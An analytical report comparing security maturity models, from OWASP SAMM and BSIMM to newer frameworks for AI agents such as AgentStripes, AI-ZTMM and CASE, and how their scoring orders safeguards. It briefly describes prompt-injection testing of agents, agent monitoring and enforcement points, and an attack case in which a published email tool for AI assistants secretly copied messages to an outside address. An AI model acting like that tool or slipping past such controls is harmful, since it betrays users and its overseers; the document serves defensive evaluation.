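OWASP SAMM includes a question about penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses: does the organisation test its applications at regular intervals? The top answer is "most or all of the applications". A firm might have twenty applications. A breach of the one that handles payments would account for 60 per cent of all the harm the firm could suffer, and the other nineteen share the remaining 40 per cent.

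| Applications tested | Score | Share of applications | Share of potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the payment system | 1.0 | 95% | 40% |
| All twenty | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Only the payment system | 0.25 | 5% | 60% |

The firm that leaves out its payment system gets full marks, and testing that system too would not raise its score. A firm that tests only its payment system gets a quarter of that score, even though it covers more of the potential harm. "Most" could literally mean eleven applications out of twenty, so a firm could get full marks with nine untested.

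Averaging makes such gaps harder to see. A practice's score is the average of its two streams, a business function's is the average of its three practices, and the overall score is the average of the five functions. If the firm stopped testing everything but the payment system, it would lose 0.75 points on this activity but only 0.025 on its overall score out of 3. The benchmark report similarly warns that scores of 0, 3 and 3 in three practices average 2, which looks mature even if the zero is for something critical.

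Parts of SAMM do address risk. In a separate activity, the organisation classifies its applications by the damage a breach could do. The level 1 question in the same stream as penetration testing is about manual review of high-risk components. Each activity also has quality criteria, which for penetration testing require qualified testers, tests designed for the particular application, and a review of the results. But these criteria concern how well the organisation tests, and the score doesn't weight the answer by the risk classification.

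The firm can avoid the problem by assessing the payment system separately, so that a lack of testing there would score 0. OWASP SAMM's *Determining scope when implementing SAMM* (2023) recommends starting small, perhaps with one team or one application. A narrow scope makes the score more informative to the assessors, but it can mislead anyone who sees only the number, since a high score may describe only the firm's most careful team.

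The example company would have this problem if it scored its agent monitoring by sessions. It would get the top answer by monitoring only the coding tool, whereas scoring the two systems separately would give the coding tool a 1 and the contractor platform a 0.

### BSIMM: what other firms do

BSIMM, the Building Security In Maturity Model, records what firms already do. Gary McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess wrote the first study. Their team knew of 35 large software security programmes and interviewed executives at nine of them, according to the software security consultancy Cigital (2009). The team turned the interviews into lists, grouped similar items, and ended up with 110 activities at three levels. The model, which now belongs to the security company Black Duck, still has four domains and twelve practices. The sixteenth edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organisations and, according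 to Black Duck (2026), is the first to leave the framework's structure unchanged.

BSIMM describes what organisations do and doesn't prescribe what they should do. *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9* compares its makers, McGraw, Migues and West, to explorers who count the jungles in which monkeys eat bananas and offer no view on how anyone should eat one. OWASP SAMM's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* quotes the rule in BSIMM's eleventh edition that frequently observed activities go in level 1, less frequent ones in level 2 and infrequent ones in level 3. In SAMM, higher levels roughly stand for doing the same thing better.

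The rule is approximate. BSIMM set its first levels by judgment and then adjusted them as data came in. It may move an activity that is much more or less common than the others at its level, with preference for moves that make the counts within each level more alike. Levels are also set within each practice, so they don't compare well between practices. In the 2018 edition, 72.5 per cent of firms tracked bugs found in live systems until they were fixed, a level 2 activity, while only 27.5 per cent did design reviews of high-risk applications, a level 1 activity.

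The same edition added an activity called "ensure cloud security basics". None of the 120 firms had received credit for it, so it started at level 3, with the rarest activities. By the 2020 edition it had moved to level 2 because more firms were doing it. But a company moving its software to the cloud in 2018 would have been unwise to leave the basics until last. A model based on frequency tends to place any new safeguard late, which makes it a weak guide for AI agents, where most safeguards are new.

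A common activity isn't necessarily effective. Firms may adopt something because a regulator demands it, a supplier sells it, or it is cheap and uncontroversial. In 2018, 84.2 per cent of the firms had identified their obligations over personal data, which the law often requires. The same share had identified gates, the points in development where a security check could stop a release, but only 35 per cent enforced them. A company that copied the majority would therefore identify gates but not use them to stop insecure releases.

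A common activity also doesn't have to come first logically. In the same data, 84.2 per cent of firms had an incident response process or worked with one, while 47.5 per cent had an inventory of the applications they were running. Responders can help without an inventory, but they may struggle to find every system that shares a fault. A rare activity may also offer little direct protection. For example, one of BSIMM's level 3 activities is publicising the firm's security work in its external marketing. Hovsepyan and Baele (2024), in *SAMM BSIMM Mapping*, defend this by arguing that public praise can raise staff expectations and improve the security culture, which is possible but would protect against attacks only indirectly.

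BSIMM's charts can add to the confusion because they plot the highest level at which a firm does any activity in each practice. FakeFirm, the invented company in McGraw and colleagues' example scorecard, does three of the four level 1 activities in code review, none at level 2 and one at level 3, so the chart would give it a 3. The full scorecard, which lists all 116 activities, is much more useful for deciding what to do next.

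### What firms adopt first

BSIMM's records also let researchers study how companies' adoption changes over time. Two papers analysed 322 assessments of 211 companies, made between 2008 and April 2020. Migues, who helped create BSIMM, co-wrote both papers.

In *Infiltrating Security into Development*, Weir, Migues and colleagues classed the 43 activities that development teams carry out as prevention (16), detection (20) or response (7). An assessment records whether an activity is present but not when it started, so they studied order using the 70 companies that had been assessed more than once. For each pair of consecutive assessments, they calculated what share of each type's activities present at the later one were new. A higher share for one type suggests that companies tend to adopt that type later.

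Companies tended to adopt prevention slightly later than detection. The share of new activities was 9 percentage points higher for prevention on average, but the standard deviation was 26 points, so in many companies prevention came earlier. The researchers had expected response to come before detection, but found no significant difference. Twelve popular activities tended to come before the rest, and this was the clearest result, with a gap of 29 points. The twelve include basic network security, outside penetration testers and tracking bugs until they are fixed. Six are detection, four are response and only two are prevention.

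Part of that last gap follows from the method, because if most companies already have an activity at their first assessment, few are left to adopt it before the second. The method also can't show the order in which a company adopted activities between two assessments. The median interval was two and a half years, which is coarse for a company planning the next twelve months.

Weir and colleagues suggest that prevention comes later because spending on it is harder to justify. A manager can easily justify paying for a response after a vulnerability turns up, and detection shows its value by finding faults, but successful prevention has no visible result. Companies may therefore need figures from detection and response before they can make a case for prevention. This seems plausible and could apply equally to AI agents. An offline monitor regularly produces flags to show to managers, while an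 access limit that prevents the same incidents gives them no such evidence.

But the paper then infers that the twelve most-used activities are probably the most cost-effective. That doesn't follow, because the data contain no breaches, losses or other outcomes. The inference is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own explanation, which cites research finding prevention more cost-effective and says that companies adopt it later anyway. If budgets shape the order, some activities are popular partly because they were easy to get approved.

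Companies didn't always keep the activities they adopted, either. Mandatory code review for all projects was among both the five activities companies most often added between assessments and the five they most often dropped. Testing against security requirements, one of the twelve popular activities, was also on the list of dropped activities. The researchers read some of this as responsibility moving from security specialists to developers. A company planning a rollout should still allow for the possibility that it may later drop safeguards it has adopted.

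The companion paper, *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility* by Weir, Migues and Williams, covers the 73 activities that a central security team carries out. It identifies a "starter pack" of eleven that tend to occur together, each present in at least 61 per cent of companies assessed since 2015. Six concern governance, such as writing a security policy, publishing the security process and training staff. The pack also includes identifying gates, which 88 per cent of companies did, but not enforcing them, which 43 per cent did.

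The authors recommend the pack as a first step because the companies include many pioneers of software security. The pack is probably a fair picture of how large firms get a programme approved and staffed. But half of the companies had at least 800 developers, and all had a dedicated security team and were willing to take part in a lengthy assessment. Companies with more security staff also performed more activities. The correlation was 0.69, which suggests that staff size accounts for about 48 per cent of the variation (0.69 squared), not the 69 per cent stated in the article. A small company that tried to copy the full list might run out of staff before it protected anything.

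### How far assessors agree at Ericsson

All of these models depend on someone judging what an organisation does. Fucci, Alégroth and colleagues (2024) tested how much that judgement varies in *Evaluating software security maturity using OWASP SAMM*. They studied a company that makes a platform for payments and mobile banking. The paper doesn't name the company, but its security lead co-wrote the paper and gives his affiliation as Ericsson, in Karlskrona, Sweden.

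Seventeen employees individually answered the 90 questions in the SAMM questionnaire, taking 49 minutes on average. They could rate how easy each question was and how confident they felt in their answer. Seven people, three of whom had also completed the questionnaire, spent about three hours in a focus group describing the company's security work. The researchers sorted 83 statements from that discussion into SAMM's streams, and one researcher then used these statements to fill in the questionnaire again.

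The two methods gave similar scores for most practices, and identical ones for security requirements and security testing. They differed by about one point, on a scale of 0 to 3, in threat assessment, secure architecture and two of the three operations practices. The focus group usually produced the lower score. If a company plans to start with its weakest practice, a difference that large could easily change which practice it chooses.

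Staff in different roles disagreed as well. They all seemed to agree only on secure deployment, which they put at about level 1. Staff who verified the software put testing against requirements at about 2, while managers put it at 1 or below. Developers seemed unaware of some of their colleagues' testing. Fucci and colleagues warn that managers who underrate one practice may spend money on it and neglect another that needs the money more.

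These differences are less reliable than they look on a chart. The survey included eight developers but only two people from operations and one architect, so the "architects' view" is one person's opinion. The analysis used descriptive statistics without significance tests, and participants left a third or more of the ease and confidence ratings blank. Both methods also relied on what employees said, so even if the results had agreed perfectly, the employees could all have been wrong about what the software was doing.

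The study supports using the low-effort survey to find disagreements, then checking those areas more closely. OWASP SAMM's *Step 2* already advises asking several people the same questions, and the *SAMM Assessment Guide* suggests asking for evidence early in an interview, since people answer more truthfully when they expect someone to check. At the example company, the contractor-platform team might report that a person reviews every flag, and an assessor could then ask to see last week's reviews.

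### Do the levels reward activity or protection?

The main criticism of maturity models is that a company can climb the levels by having the right activities in place, even if those activities don't make it safer. OWASP SAMM's benchmark report acknowledges that a team with a low score can raise it without much real work, such as by quickly designing a training programme or updating its policies. It also finds that organisations struggle to show how their security spending affects real risk. The scores can't show this effect either, because they measure what the spending directly produces.

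Defenders reply that this misuses the models. The SAMM team calls it "score chasing" and says that an overall score of 1.2 out of 3 may be exactly right for some organisations. It recommends measuring progress towards a risk-based target, without letting a surplus in one area offset a shortfall in another. OWASP SAMM (2023) adds that scores become meaningful when compared over time or with the organisation's own targets. SAMM version 2 also includes quality criteria for judging whether people do an activity properly. BSIMM's makers never claimed that their levels measured protection.

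The reply is partly right, because a company that sets sensible targets and answers honestly will learn a good deal from the exercise. But the firm with the untested payment system would still reach 100 per cent of its target for penetration testing, this year and next. Targets also describe where a company wants to end up but not the order of work, so two companies with the same target could reach it in very different ways, one of them leaving the payment system exposed for years. Choosing an order still depends on knowing where the harm is, and the SAMM team treats deciding how much risk is acceptable as outside its scoring guidance.

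A company could keep SAMM's questions but measure each activity by the share of the company's potential harm it covers, instead of the share of applications. The SAMM team objects to customised scoring because the results can't be compared with other organisations' scores. However, the first benchmark report had data from only 30 assessments, mostly of large multinationals, so most companies would lose very little by giving up that comparison.

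## Maturity models proposed for AI systems and agents

A maturity model written for AI agents could avoid some of the problems with SAMM's scoring, for instance by basing scores on how dangerous each action is instead of counting applications. Researchers and industry groups proposed many such models in 2025 and 2026. The models differ in what they put first and in how their makers tested them, but none comes with evidence that organisations following its order had fewer incidents.

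### What the models put first

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, designed its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) for a company's whole security programme rather than a single AI project. The model has twelve categories in three domains and grades each category on five levels. The Alliance says most programmes need to start with the foundational domain, which covers governance, the technical enforcement of governance decisions, identity and access, and security monitoring. The structural domain protects the infrastructure, models, applications and data of each deployment. The procedural domain, which includes incident response, usually develops in parallel but matures later.

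At the example company, this order would limit what agents' credentials can reach before anyone tuned the safeguards in each application, which seems sensible. The order also puts monitoring early while incident response matures late, which is less reassuring because each makes the other more useful. But the monitoring category includes the routines security staff use to handle alerts, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

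The order is also loose. Level 4 in some categories assumes Level 3 in others, but the Cloud Security Alliance offers these dependencies as guidance, "not strict gates". It tells companies to prioritise by risk and advises against aiming for Level 5 everywhere. It chose each level's objectives to distinguish that level from the others, so a company's level shows how developed its programme is but not how much harm it prevents.

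OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment, released in August 2025, adapts SAMM to AI and keeps its three levels, so it probably shares SAMM's tendency to put easier activities first. The preliminary Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in December 2025, ranks outcomes instead of grading organisations. It gives each outcome a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) in each of three areas, which are securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The same outcome can rank differently in each area. These rankings help a company with one urgent problem, but they don't show which outcomes depend on one another.

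*An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) leaves priorities to the organisation. Under zero trust, a system verifies every request, wherever it comes from. The paper's model, AI-ZTMM, extends one from the US cyber security agency CISA and has 41 security functions, with four maturity levels and no overall score. It also includes a rule for finding the actions that most need control. The organisation rates each action on seven factors, such as how hard it is to reverse and how sensitive the data is, and treats it as high-risk if at least two ratings are high. A high-risk action then needs conditions such as human approval, or a ban if no control would make the risk acceptable. Deleting the only copy of a large dataset would rate high on both difficulty of reversal and scope of impact, so the organisation would have to restrict it at any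 maturity level. This rule comes much closer to setting priorities by harm than SAMM's scoring does.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets a stricter order. The company first puts an enforcement point, which checks actions against policy, on every path by which an agent can act. Until then, agents may observe and propose but not act. To complete this phase, the company checks that its systems have recorded no agent actions over a target period of 30 days. The paper notes that the meaning of a zero count depends on how much the record covers. If the contractor platform keeps no logs, for example, zero recorded actions there would prove nothing. This order does well on the stage-by-stage test, because if a company stops before the enforcement points are ready, its agents can't act on its systems. However, the company gets much less work out of them.

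Other maturity models combine safeguards with autonomy. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), Level 2 introduces managed identities and logging, and Level 4 adds a central program that coordinates agents and sets their priorities. A hospital at Level 4 therefore has more autonomous agents as well as better governance, so its total risk could be higher or lower than at a lower level. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) doesn't set an order. Its levels describe different arrangements, and the paper warns that higher levels aren't inherently better and may be inappropriate when little is at stake.

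### AgentStripes: grading the evidence for a safeguard

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) assesses one released version of an agent and awards it from 0 to 7 stripes. It rates 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a limit and whether consequential actions wait for approval, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). It separately grades the evidence behind each rating.

| Evidence level | Where the evidence comes from | Credit |
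|---|---|---|
| E0 | No assessment was possible | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Testing independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

A capability's score is its rating divided by three, multiplied by the evidence credit. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation therefore scores 0.50 (3/3 × 0.50), slightly more than an adequate one visible in the code, which scores 0.47 (2/3 × 0.70). The average of these scores, weighted by severity, is converted to a score out of 100, and each 12.5 points equals one stripe.

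Three gates can hold an agent below the level its score has earned. It stays at 0 stripes if nobody has documented its purpose, other people can't run it, its tools lack clear descriptions, or its published code contains live passwords. It can't pass 1 stripe until six safeguards are at least adequate:

- limits on how long a run can continue
- errors that the agent reports or handles
- protection of passwords and keys
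- separation of untrusted text from instructions
- control of consequential actions
- isolation of any code the agent runs

To earn more than 2 stripes, the agent must show the safety behaviours in actual runs. The developer's own runs are enough for stripes 3 and 4, while stripe 7 requires independent testing. In the runs that test untrusted text, the agent faces at least 20 prompt injection attacks that the developer hasn't seen, at least five times each, and it fails if any of them triggers a consequential action.

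The gates set a sensible order, in which developers first make the agent possible to check, then build the main safeguards, then show that the safeguards work. The other capabilities can come in any order because Naik and colleagues think agents differ too much for a single sequence. A high score elsewhere can't make up for a missing approval step. However, under the current rules, a developer can pass the first two gates on documentation alone.

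The gates also leave out several measures that matter in a rollout. The current version of AgentStripes treats least privilege, monitoring of runs and an emergency stop as emerging practices, which count only when they raise the score, so an agent that lacks all three is not marked down. The next version will count least privilege normally. BSIMM puts new safeguards at a similar disadvantage.

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public code repositories, with language models as judges. They used only code and documentation, so no agent could get more than 2 stripes. Seventeen agents got 1 stripe, one got 2, and the levels of the other twelve were undetermined because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files. When a new panel judged the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but when the judges were shown different evidence, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. Lowering the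 safety gate's requirement from adequate to basic would have changed 13 of the 30 levels. The researchers set that requirement by their own judgement and revised the rules after seeing the first results. They write that, until they complete a further study, any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures "would be unsupported".

### Scores that rise by construction

Employees who use ChatGPT or Claude at work through personal accounts can send company data where their employer can't see it. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) proposes five levels for governing this practice. The first is a ban with no technical controls, and later levels add seven types of control, such as tools that block the transfer of sensitive files.

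The coverage score is the number of active control types divided by seven. The authors assume that a company can enforce only a quarter of what existing frameworks cover when employees own the accounts, which gives a starting gap of about 0.77. The gap at each level is then:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × coverage)

| Level | Active control types | Coverage | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 | 0% | 0.77 |
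| 2. Awareness | 1 | 14% | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 | 43% | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 | 86% | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 | 100% | 0.08 |

Each of the seven controls lowers the gap by the same amount, about 0.10, so all 5,040 possible adoption orders are equally good under the formula. The model's overall governance score, which rises from 1.3 to 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 5, also uses estimates of how much each control reduces risk. No control in the model can increase risk, so this score would also rise in any order.

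Bello and Hastings acknowledge that coverage rises "by construction" and that the model shows the direction of the effect, not measured amounts. When they varied the starting assumption and the weights, the gap still shrank at every level, but they explain that none of those changes could have reversed the trend. The result therefore can't confirm that their order is right.

The paper's finding that a ban leaves risk close to the baseline has the same origin, since the ban is the level with no technical controls. The finding may well be true anyway. The paper cites survey evidence that most people who use unapproved tools know the policy, and argues that a ban without a usable alternative leads people to hide their use. That would be a form of displacement, but the evidence for it comes from outside the calculation.

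The paper also warns that partial governance gives only partial protection, and that a false sense of security is itself a risk. Its formulas omit this risk because they assume that adding a control makes no one less careful. A score based on them would count the example company's spring stage as progress, despite the dropped approvals.

A simulation can have the same problem less obviously. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) proposes the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels across twelve domains. The model is meant to control agent sprawl, the build-up of duplicate, abandoned and unapproved agents in a company. Acharya ran 750 simulations across five business scenarios and the five levels. Simulated organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4 per cent fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1, and the differences between all the levels were statistically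 significant (p < 0.001).

Significance here means that the simulated levels differ by more than chance variation between runs. Whether the result holds for real organisations depends on the simulation's rules. For example, if a programmer specifies that each level has half the incident rate of the level below, Level 5 will have about 94 per cent fewer incidents than Level 1 (1 − 0.5⁴), and with enough runs that difference will meet any significance threshold.

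Simulation is more informative when results emerge from interactions that nobody specified directly, as when extra flags lengthen a review queue and delay the response to every case. To test an order of adoption, a simulation also has to compare it with other orders. Acharya compares only the levels within one sequence, so even perfectly realistic rules would not show whether a company should take the steps in a different order.

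### Whether the activities suit the failures

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that models such as Acharya's and Microsoft's measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether the activities suit the way the system fails. A rule that keeps one agent stable may not stop an error spreading among two hundred agents that share a memory. A review board can approve a deployment but be unable to keep up with what the agents then do.

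The paper's alternative has four layers: single agents, groups of interacting agents, human oversight and the operation of the whole fleet. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the overall index is 0.6 times the weakest layer's score plus 0.4 times the average. A company with 0.25 on three layers and 0 on interactions scores 0.075. Raising interactions to 0.25 lifts the index to 0.25, while the same improvement in any other layer lifts it only to 0.10. The paper therefore advises companies to fund the weakest layer first.

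The objection is a good one, and AgentStripes partly meets it by requiring agents to demonstrate safety behaviours in runs. But the funding advice comes from the formula, which treats the layers as equally important regardless of how much harm passes through them. Telukunta and colleagues also classified 62 documented agent failures by the earliest layer that could have interrupted each one. That layer was the control of a single agent in 52 cases and the interaction between agents in only seven. On that evidence, many companies should probably get their single-agent controls working before they monitor interactions, even if interactions are their weakest layer.

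The paper's reply is that failures rarely stay in one layer. It found more than one layer involved in 82 per cent of the cases, and interactions played some part in 27 per cent. Few companies yet run large groups of agents, so past incidents may also understate the danger. That is a reason to add interaction monitoring before expanding such groups, but a company with a handful of separate agents can reasonably wait.

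They also scored 35 companies' agent deployments from public documents. All 35 fell in the lowest band because none showed evidence of managing interactions. They counted missing evidence as missing capability, but companies may not publish details of their safeguards. Scoring from documents also brings back part of the original problem, since a document can show that a mechanism exists but seldom that it works.

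### Expert review, case mapping and field use

Expert review can catch missing or impractical controls, but experts may share the same untested beliefs about which controls should come first. The Cloud Security Alliance received more than 600 public comments on the structure of its model, but Mogull (2026) reported in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the objectives within each category had not yet been through public review. Mok and colleagues revised AI-ZTMM over six monthly sessions with eleven security experts, who reached agreement through discussion without a formal vote.

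Case mapping compares a model's controls with past incidents. Mok and colleagues took 38 cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, and two coders examined 211 steps in those attacks. CISA's existing model had no relevant control for 126 of the steps, and AI-ZTMM addressed 95 of those. In one case, an attacker published an email tool for AI assistants that worked normally for 15 versions, then added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. A step counted as addressed if the model contained a relevant criterion, whether or not the control would have stopped the attack. The coders matched steps to functions, not maturity levels, so the result supports the list of controls but not any order for adopting them.

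Bello and Hastings map four incidents and a pattern from healthcare onto their ladder, without claiming that the controls would have prevented them. One is a 2023 court case in which a lawyer filed rulings that ChatGPT had invented. This did not require sensitive data to leave the firm, so a tool that blocks data transfers would not have caught it. The case is evidence that a company can adopt many controls and still lack the one it needs, which here was a person checking the output.

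| Model | What comes first | How its makers tested it | Use in a real organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISMM (Cloud Security Alliance) | Governance, identity and monitoring | Public comments on its structure | None reported at release |
| AgentStripes (Naik and colleagues) | Basic checks and safeguards, then demonstrations | 30 public code repositories | None; assessed code only |
| AI-ZTMM (Mok and colleagues) | The organisation decides | Expert review and 38 attack cases | None |
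| Governance model (Acharya) | Five levels across twelve domains | 750 simulation runs | None; simulation only |
| Bring your own AI (Bello and Hastings) | A ban, then data controls | Calculation and retrospective cases | None |
| CASE (Telukunta and colleagues) | The weakest layer | 62 failures and 35 deployments, from public sources | Scored from outside only |

Field use is rare and has so far been narrow. Naik and colleagues' review of other models includes one for AI-assisted software development that rests on a single practitioner's four-month report. Another study compared two companies' scores, and a third used interviews to place twelve companies on a six-level scale. These studies show that people can apply the scales to real companies, but testing whether a higher level is safer would require tracking what happens to the companies afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance says that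 hundreds of organisations have used the cloud security model it based AISMM on. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms they recommend on large agent platforms, but this is more experience with the individual safeguards than a trial of the levels.

Naik and colleagues have proposed an experiment that would directly test part of an adoption order. They would compare two groups of agents with equal scores, one held back by the safety gate and one not, and count how often each breaks the rules under authorised attack. They want to see a difference of at least 10 percentage points. If the agents held back did no worse than the others, there would be little reason to insist on the gate's six safeguards first.

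## Security frameworks that prescribe an order

AgentStripes holds an agent back until it has six particular safeguards. Three well-known computer security frameworks each use a different rule to decide what comes first. The CIS Controls begin with cheap measures that work against many kinds of attack. Australia's Essential Eight has an organisation bring eight measures to the same level before strengthening any of them further. CMMC, a US programme for defence contractors, lets a company postpone minor requirements for a few months but not the essential ones.

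### CIS Controls: cheap, broad protection first

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, publishes a list of 153 recommended safeguards. Organisations repeatedly asked CIS what to do first, so the experts who maintain the list sorted it into three Implementation Groups by cost and difficulty. Group 1 contains the 56 cheapest and easiest safeguards, which CIS thinks every organisation should have. Groups 2 and 3 are for organisations that face more sophisticated attacks or hold more critical data. In Government Technology's *CIS Releases New Data Road Maps to Guide Cyber Upgrades*, CIS executive Curtis Dukes advises organisations to finish Group 1 and then use a risk assessment to decide what else they need.

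SAMM also puts easier measures first, but CIS checked its order against data on attacks, using its Community Defense Model. To build the first version, CIS (2020) took the five most important types of attack from breach reports, mainly an annual one by the telecoms company Verizon. It then described each type as a set of techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use at each step, and worked out which safeguards defend against each technique. For example, criminals seeking a ransom might log in with a stolen password, delete a firm's backups and encrypt its files. If a safeguard defends against the use of stolen passwords, CIS counts that technique as covered.

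CIS (2021) published these results for Group 1 in version 2.0:

| Attack type | Share of its techniques that Group 1 defends against |
|---|---|
| Malware | 77% |
| Ransomware | 78% |
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Insider privilege and misuse | 86% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% |

Adopting all 153 safeguards raises the ransomware figure to 92 per cent. Across the five attack types together, Group 1 covers 77 per cent of techniques and the full set 91 per cent. For the whole ATT&CK catalogue, the figures are 74 and 86 per cent. A little over a third of the safeguards therefore cover most of what the full list does, and the other 97 add only 12 percentage points across the catalogue. These figures support starting with Group 1 over trying to do everything at once, but they don't show that Group 1 is better than another set of safeguards that would cost the same.

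### Why techniques addressed are not attacks prevented

The model counts a technique if a safeguard can mitigate or detect it, as CIS explained before the release, so the 86 per cent is not the share of attacks that the full list would stop. Detection prevents harm only if someone responds in time. The count also assumes that the organisation has installed the safeguard everywhere and that it works. Every technique has the same weight, however often attackers use it.

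Attacks also combine techniques, so the share of attacks prevented can be far above or below the share of techniques blocked. Suppose an attack has five steps, with four techniques available to the attacker at each step, and safeguards completely block three of the four every time. The safeguards then block 75 per cent of techniques. An attacker who chooses at random and gets one try at each step succeeds about once in a thousand attempts (0.25⁵), while an attacker who knows which technique is still open at each step succeeds every time.

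The percentages also depend a good deal on how analysts match safeguards to attack techniques. Group 1 covered 100 per cent of the insider techniques in version 1.0 but 86 per cent in version 2.0. Coverage of targeted intrusion techniques rose, from 80 per cent for the full list in version 1.0 to 83 per cent for Group 1 alone a year later. Between the two versions, CIS revised its controls, used newer attack data and divided the techniques more finely. Tripwire, a security company, notes that some techniques in the catalogue have no matching safeguard. Insurance claims and breach records are a better guide to how many attacks the safeguards prevent.

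### The Essential Eight: level across the board

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which published the advice on agents described earlier, also runs the Essential Eight. These are its minimum measures for protecting an ordinary office network:

- installing security updates for applications
- installing security updates for operating systems
- multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two proofs of identity
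- restricting administrative privileges
- application control, which allows only approved programs to run
- restricting macros, the small programs inside Microsoft Office documents
- removing or limiting risky features in everyday applications
- regular backups

ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), last updated in November 2023, grades each measure from 0 to 3. Level 1 is meant to protect against attackers who use widely available tools on whichever target is weakest, Level 2 against those who put more effort into a chosen target and into getting around common defences, and Level 3 against those who adapt to the particular weaknesses they find.

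ASD advises organisations to reach the same level in all eight measures before going higher in any, because the eight complement one another and cover different threats. According to ASD's *Essential Eight Maturity Model FAQ* (2021), organisations used to adopt the measures individually, and some spent their resources raising a few to a high level while neglecting others. ASD considered the result "imbalanced" and in July 2021 began treating the eight as a package. The model draws on ASD's experience of responding to incidents and helping organisations adopt the measures, so the advice is an informed judgement rather than the result of a trial.

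An organisation's overall level is that of its least mature measure. If it leaves out a whole measure that it could technically have adopted, ASD will generally put it at Level 0, however good the other seven are. This weakest-link reasoning fits measures that close different ways into a network. It fits backups less well, because they limit the damage after an attacker gets in.

The rule allows an organisation to use a substitute that gives equivalent protection, and to adopt a Level 3 requirement early if that saves money. For instance, it might buy smartcards now instead of password tokens that it would have to replace a year later.

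Monitoring came fairly late in this order. In the July 2021 revision, Level 1 was mostly prevention and backups, Level 2 added logging, and Level 3 added monitoring of the logs. A company that starts its AI rollout with an offline monitor does almost the reverse. ASD has since given detection more weight and now advises government agencies to prioritize effective logging.

Since July 2022, Australia's core government agencies have had to reach Level 2 in all eight measures. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports a survey that also includes government companies and other bodies that don't have to comply. The table shows the share at Level 2 or higher for each financial year ending in June.

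| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Updating operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Updating applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Limiting application features | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restricting administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
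| All eight | 25% | 15% | 22% |

Most of the decline in 2024 came from stricter requirements. ASD tightened Level 2 in November 2023, for example by no longer accepting security questions as proof of identity, so agencies that had changed nothing could drop a level.

Organisations that reach Level 2 in one measure tend to reach it in the others. If the results for each measure were independent, fewer than 1 per cent of organisations would have reached Level 2 in all eight in 2025, but 22 per cent did. The rest seem to be uneven across the measures, and for them the overall level has the same drawback as a staged CMMI rating, because it does not reflect partial progress.

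Many organisations' measures will stay uneven for some time. In the same survey, 59 per cent said that old technology had affected their ability to adopt the eight measures. Although 91 per cent had a plan to improve their security, only 83 per cent of those had funded it, which leaves about a quarter of all respondents without a funded plan. The levelling rule sets a target for that quarter but doesn't specify which of several weak measures to fix first.

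ASD has begun to replace the single overall level. On 15 October 2026 it launched the ASD Essentials, which has separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services, and it will maintain the Essential Eight alongside the new framework during the transition. The new framework groups business functions and assets with similar risks into domains and rates each domain separately, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). An organisation could then prioritise its most critical systems and have its ratings reflect that.

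### CMMC: essentials that a company may not postpone

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether US defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, began adding it to contracts on 10 November 2025 and is phasing it in over three years. Level 2 has 110 requirements taken from a NIST standard, and Level 3 adds 24 more, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

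At CMMC Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet. The regulation's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* bases each deduction on how much harm the gap could do.

| Points lost | Likely effect of the gap | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of protected information | 42 |
| 3 or 5 | Depends on whether the measure is partly in place | 2 |
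| 3 | A specific and confined effect | 14 |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 |

The remaining requirement is a system security plan, which describes every system the assessment covers. Without one, the assessor can't complete the assessment. A contractor that met only this requirement would score minus 203.

A contractor that falls short can still get a conditional status under another section of the regulation, *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*. It must score at least 88 of the 110 points (80 per cent), and it may postpone only requirements worth one point, with one exception for encryption that works but lacks official validation. The status expires if the contractor does not meet the postponed requirements within 180 days.

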